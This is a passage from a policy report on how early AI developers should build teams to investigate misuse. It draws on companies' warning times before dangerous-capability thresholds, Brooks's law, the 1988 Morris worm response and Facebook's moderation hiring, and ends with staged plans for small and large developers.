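Finally, a developer can build readiness in stages. Logs, a named on-call lead and a phone number at the FBI prevent some harm long before the account links work. They also cost very little, so the developer gains nothing by delaying them until the date in the formula.

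### How much warning developers have had

Nobody can calculate F precisely, but the record since early 2025 gives some idea of how long the warnings last.

On 25 February 2025, OpenAI wrote in its safety report on the research tool deep research that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. In its June notice, described earlier, it said that upcoming models would reach the "High" level. It gave no exact date, but *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (Axios, 2025) reported that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some successors of its o3 model to reach that level. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent on 17 July and treated it as High.

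When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it noted that future models might soon cross its threshold for help with biological and similar weapons. It then decided to put stronger safeguards on its next most advanced model whether or not that model needed them. It wanted to be ready before the safeguards were compulsory, and it expected to need several attempts to get them right. Anthropic switched them on for Claude Opus 4 in May, before it had determined whether the model required them.

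On 19 November, OpenAI predicted in its *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025) that models would cross the High threshold for hacking "in the near future". Three weeks later, in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), the company said it was planning as though each new model could reach that threshold. It first treated a launch that way on 5 February, according to its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026).

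| Public warning | First model released with the stronger safeguards | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on biology, 25 February 2025 | ChatGPT Agent, 17 July 2025 | 142 days |
| OpenAI on biology, 18 June 2025 | ChatGPT Agent, 17 July 2025 | 29 days |
| Anthropic on biology, February 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | About 3 months |
| OpenAI on hacking, 19 November 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | 78 days |
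| OpenAI on hacking, 10 December 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | 57 days |

The longest of these warnings came less than five months before the release, and the longest chain of tasks takes at least 13 months. A developer that waited for such a warning before hiring its first investigator would not be ready until at least eight months after the release.

These are public dates, and the companies' own staff presumably saw the test results sooner. The release dates are also only a rough guide to when the capabilities arrived, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that either ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5.3-Codex reached its High threshold and treated both as High as a precaution. The actual warning time may therefore have been somewhat longer, but it would have to be about three times as long to cover even the shortest version of the chain.

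Both companies had already begun work on safeguards when they gave their warnings. OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT Agent built on more than a year of work. The company had tried early versions on o3, which was below the threshold, and used that experience to fix problems in how its staff reviewed cases. Anthropic had been testing its classifiers with outside researchers since 2024. By the time GPT-5.3-Codex came out, OpenAI listed threat intelligence among the safeguards it was deploying (Fortune, 2026). Trying the system on a less dangerous model is probably the best use of an early start, because mistakes there do less harm.

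Test scores can also change too fast to give useful warning. On one kind of hacking challenge, OpenAI's models scored 27 percent in August 2025 and 76 percent in November. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, whereas the best models of two years earlier could barely manage beginners' tasks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) called the Mythos model's skill at exploiting software flaws a "step-change". A developer that had planned to start hiring when its model passed 50 percent on some test might have found that its next model scored well above that threshold.

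Anthropic responded to that jump by restricting access to give itself more time. *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 7 April, said the company did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic gave the model to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, and planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. Fable 5 reached the public nine weeks later. Nine weeks is long enough to set up identity checks or change the consumer terms, but much too short to recruit an investigator. The vetting took longer to settle, and Anthropic did not launch a version with three levels of access until October.

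Developers whose models trail the leaders' get advance warning. When OpenAI or Anthropic announces that a model has crossed a threshold, a smaller company knows that its own next model, or the one after, may cross it too.

### Whether money can buy the capacity later

Even a rich company can't just hire all these people when it needs them, partly because money doesn't shorten some of the tasks. Paying more won't speed up a European regulator's answer or a security clearance, and it won't recover logs that the developer never kept.

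New staff also slow down the people already there. Fred Brooks, who had managed large software projects at IBM, wrote in 1975 that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks’ law* (2014) explains that newcomers have to learn about the project from the people working on it, which takes those people away from the work. The developer gets the time back only if the newcomers stay long enough after their training.

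The six investigators in the staffing example have 180 hours a week for cases. If six newcomers join and each needs eight hours a week of an experienced colleague's time for ten weeks, the team has 132 hours a week for cases during the training, 27 percent less than before, and loses 480 hours in total. After that it has 360 hours a week and makes up the loss in under three weeks. The hiring is clearly worthwhile if the surge lasts six months, but over the first 12 weeks or so the developer would have closed more cases without it. If 20 newcomers had arrived together, training them would have taken 160 of the 180 hours.

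Brooks called his law an "outrageous oversimplification", according to Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*. The law applies more to tracing a state hacking group than to reviewing spam, which newcomers can learn from written rules. It is still a good reason to hire investigators a few at a time.

Developers that wait until their models become dangerous will also be competing with each other to hire virologists or hacking specialists. Anthropic switched on its stronger biological safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI followed in July. OpenAI released the first model it treated as having High hacking capability in February 2026, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Both times, the two companies' models reached the same kind of danger about two months apart.

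Retainers strengthen the case for hiring later, though. A retainer is a contract signed in advance with an outside firm, which can supply specialists within hours or days. OpenAI brought in several outside organisations after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic works with threat intelligence companies that watch public forums and black markets for ways around its safeguards. The weakness of a retainer is that the firm has promised the same people to other clients. If a new model lets criminals attack hundreds of companies in one week, those companies will all call at once. The contract should therefore guarantee a minimum number of named specialists and a response time.

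Another possibility is secondment, in which one organisation lends an employee to another for a few months, but the choice of lender can create legal risks. An FBI agent who sits with the investigators and reads users' chats could turn a private search into a government one, with the constitutional problems described earlier. An investigator on loan from a rival developer raises antitrust questions. The developer's own security department is the easiest source, if its head agrees not to call the person back in the first emergency.

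A developer can also add AI investigators overnight, but they still need stored conversations to read and experienced people to check their conclusions.

### The Morris worm of 1988

The first computer emergency response team is a good example of capacity built quickly after an incident. On the evening of 2 November 1988, a worm written by Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, began copying itself across the early internet. Within 24 hours it had hit an estimated 6,000 of about 60,000 connected computers, according to the FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018). Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analysed the worm, sent out fixes and had largely removed it within 48 hours. By early December the Pentagon's research agency was setting up a permanent coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh.

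Records from the time support starting early, even though the response took only two days and the institution was set up in about a month. The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) credits the cure to an informal network of computer scientists who already knew each other, and adds that the government would need their trust to use that network again. Berkeley had help from Unix specialists who "luckily happened to be in town" for a workshop. Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, had no Unix expert on site. It received conflicting advice and didn't get the first repair until Thursday evening, almost a day after Berkeley noticed the attack. One warning sent from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT because the worm had slowed the network that carried it.

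Participants at the meeting recommended a response team whose members had agreed in advance how to mobilise, and wanted the police involved in the planning. The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) attributed the escape from a major catastrophe to "a few talented people" and to the nature of the worm, which spread widely but wasn't designed to destroy data.

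The new centre was also easier to build than a misuse team. It connected experts and passed on warnings, using an existing institute's offices and staff. It didn't have to read private conversations, ban paying customers or decide whether a scientist was making a weapon. An AI developer could set up something similar in a month, and should, but there would still have to be investigators somewhere for it to connect.

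### Facebook after 2017

Facebook tried to build capacity late on a much larger scale. It had 4,500 content reviewers in the spring of 2017, when it was criticized for violent videos, and it soon promised more staff to check political advertisements (Quartz, *Facebook is hiring more people to moderate content than Twitter has*). That autumn, after Russians were found to have bought such advertisements, it told US senators that it would double its safety and security staff to 20,000 by the end of 2018, a figure that included contract workers, according to The Independent. It had about 7,500 moderators in March 2018 (Fortune, 2018) and about 15,000 by December, among roughly 30,000 people working on safety (Facebook, 2018).

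Facebook doubled its reviewers in nine months and more than tripled them in a little over a year and a half, mostly through outside firms. Facebook's *Our Commitment to Our Content Reviewers* (2019) names Accenture, which then employed over 450,000 people, along with Cognizant and Genpact. This case is evidence that a company can add reviewers quickly.

The quality of reviews took longer to improve. On a November 2018 call, Facebook admitted that its reviewers made "a fair number of mistakes" and said it had started building an appeals process for removed posts only that year. A developer that adds reviewers in a hurry should expect more wrongful bans and have its appeals staff ready first.

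Facebook hired Burmese-speaking reviewers too late in Myanmar. Reuters found that its outsourced team hired its first two Burmese speakers around 2015, when hatred of the Rohingya minority was already spreading on the site. In August 2017 the army began a campaign that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya out of the country. A year later Facebook admitted that it had been "too slow" (Laursen, 2018). It had over 60 Myanmar-language reviewers by June 2018, according to Global Voices, and 99 by November, according to Frontier Myanmar's *On social media, cleaning up isn’t easy*.

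Once Facebook made Burmese a priority, it added more than 30 reviewers in five months, so it evidently could have hired them in 2016. An AI developer should expect hiring specialists to take longer, because virologists who can investigate abuse are much harder to find than people who speak Burmese, a language with tens of millions of speakers.

The evidence suggests that only some capacity has to be built in advance. A developer can quickly add people to read routine flags if it already has logs, written rules and experienced staff to train them. The logs, the experienced staff and the trust of officials take longer to get.

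### What the team does before the emergency

AI developers already face plenty of misuse, so executives need not worry that a team built for a future danger will sit idle. The investigators who would trace a state's attack on a power grid can work on fraud, extortion and stolen API keys in the year before it. That work produces the confirmed cases that the account-linking software needs, and gives officials a reason to trust the developer's warnings.

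The team's everyday work also changes the result of the timing rule. If that work is worth $800,000 a month and the team costs $1 million a month, each month of being early costs a net $200,000, and F falls from 5 percent to about 1 percent. With the same steady monthly chance as before, the developer should have started almost 14 months ago instead of nine.

The objection is stronger for specialists who are rarely needed. A developer may see few serious biological cases in a month, and at a small company, a biologist's other duties, such as vetting applicants for trusted access, may not fill a week. A small company would do better with a part-time adviser on a retainer.

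If fraud cases take up all of a team's hours, nobody will be free when a more dangerous case arrives. The response plan should list the work that staff will drop first, such as investigations of spam networks, and staff should actually drop it during exercises.

### A sequence for a small and a large developer

The two sequences below are for developers with no incident-response or threat-intelligence capacity. One is for a small developer with a few dozen employees that sells access to one model. The other is for a large developer that has millions of users, offers several products and sells through cloud companies.

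| When | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | Change the terms and start the logs; name an on-call lead and deputies; write a plan; call the FBI field office | Do the same; advertise for investigators and biologists; open talks with cloud companies; look for a clearance sponsor |
| Months 2–3 | Sign retainers with a security firm and a biologist; move one engineer to abuse work; hold a four-hour exercise | Move experienced staff from the security team; begin changing business contracts; approach government testing institutes |
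| Months 4–9 | Hire one experienced investigator; buy identity checks; join an existing sharing centre | Start linking accounts from the transferred staff's cases; connect bans across products; train the first outside hires |
| Months 10–15 | Link accounts with simple rules; ban test accounts; repeat the exercise | Rehearse with agencies and cloud companies; apply for the new specialists' clearances; try everything on a less dangerous model |
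| After month 15 | Add a second investigator and a biologist if cases justify them | Bring in cleared specialists; extend the work to nuclear and other secret subjects |

The small developer can avoid some of this work by offering less. If it doesn't offer zero data retention, it doesn't need the special monitoring that goes with it. It can block detailed virology for everyone, which will annoy some honest scientists but spares the developer from deciding which of them to trust. Clearances and round-the-clock shifts can wait, perhaps permanently. If its next model approaches a dangerous capability before the investigator has started work, the developer should sell that model only to a few customers it knows, whose traffic one engineer and an outside firm can watch.

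The large developer can't avoid the slow tasks by simplifying, so it has to start them all in the first month. Its cloud partners and business customers decide when to sign, and the government decides when to grant a clearance. Each process can take most of a year and needs little effort from the developer, but it doesn't begin until the developer writes to the other party.

A developer can wait until the weeks after a release to buy more identity checks, hire contractors to read routine flags and improve its appeal form, because other companies already sell these services or the work is simple. It can also postpone building a classifier for a danger that its models are far from posing. It shouldn't postpone keeping logs, even if it has nobody to read them yet.
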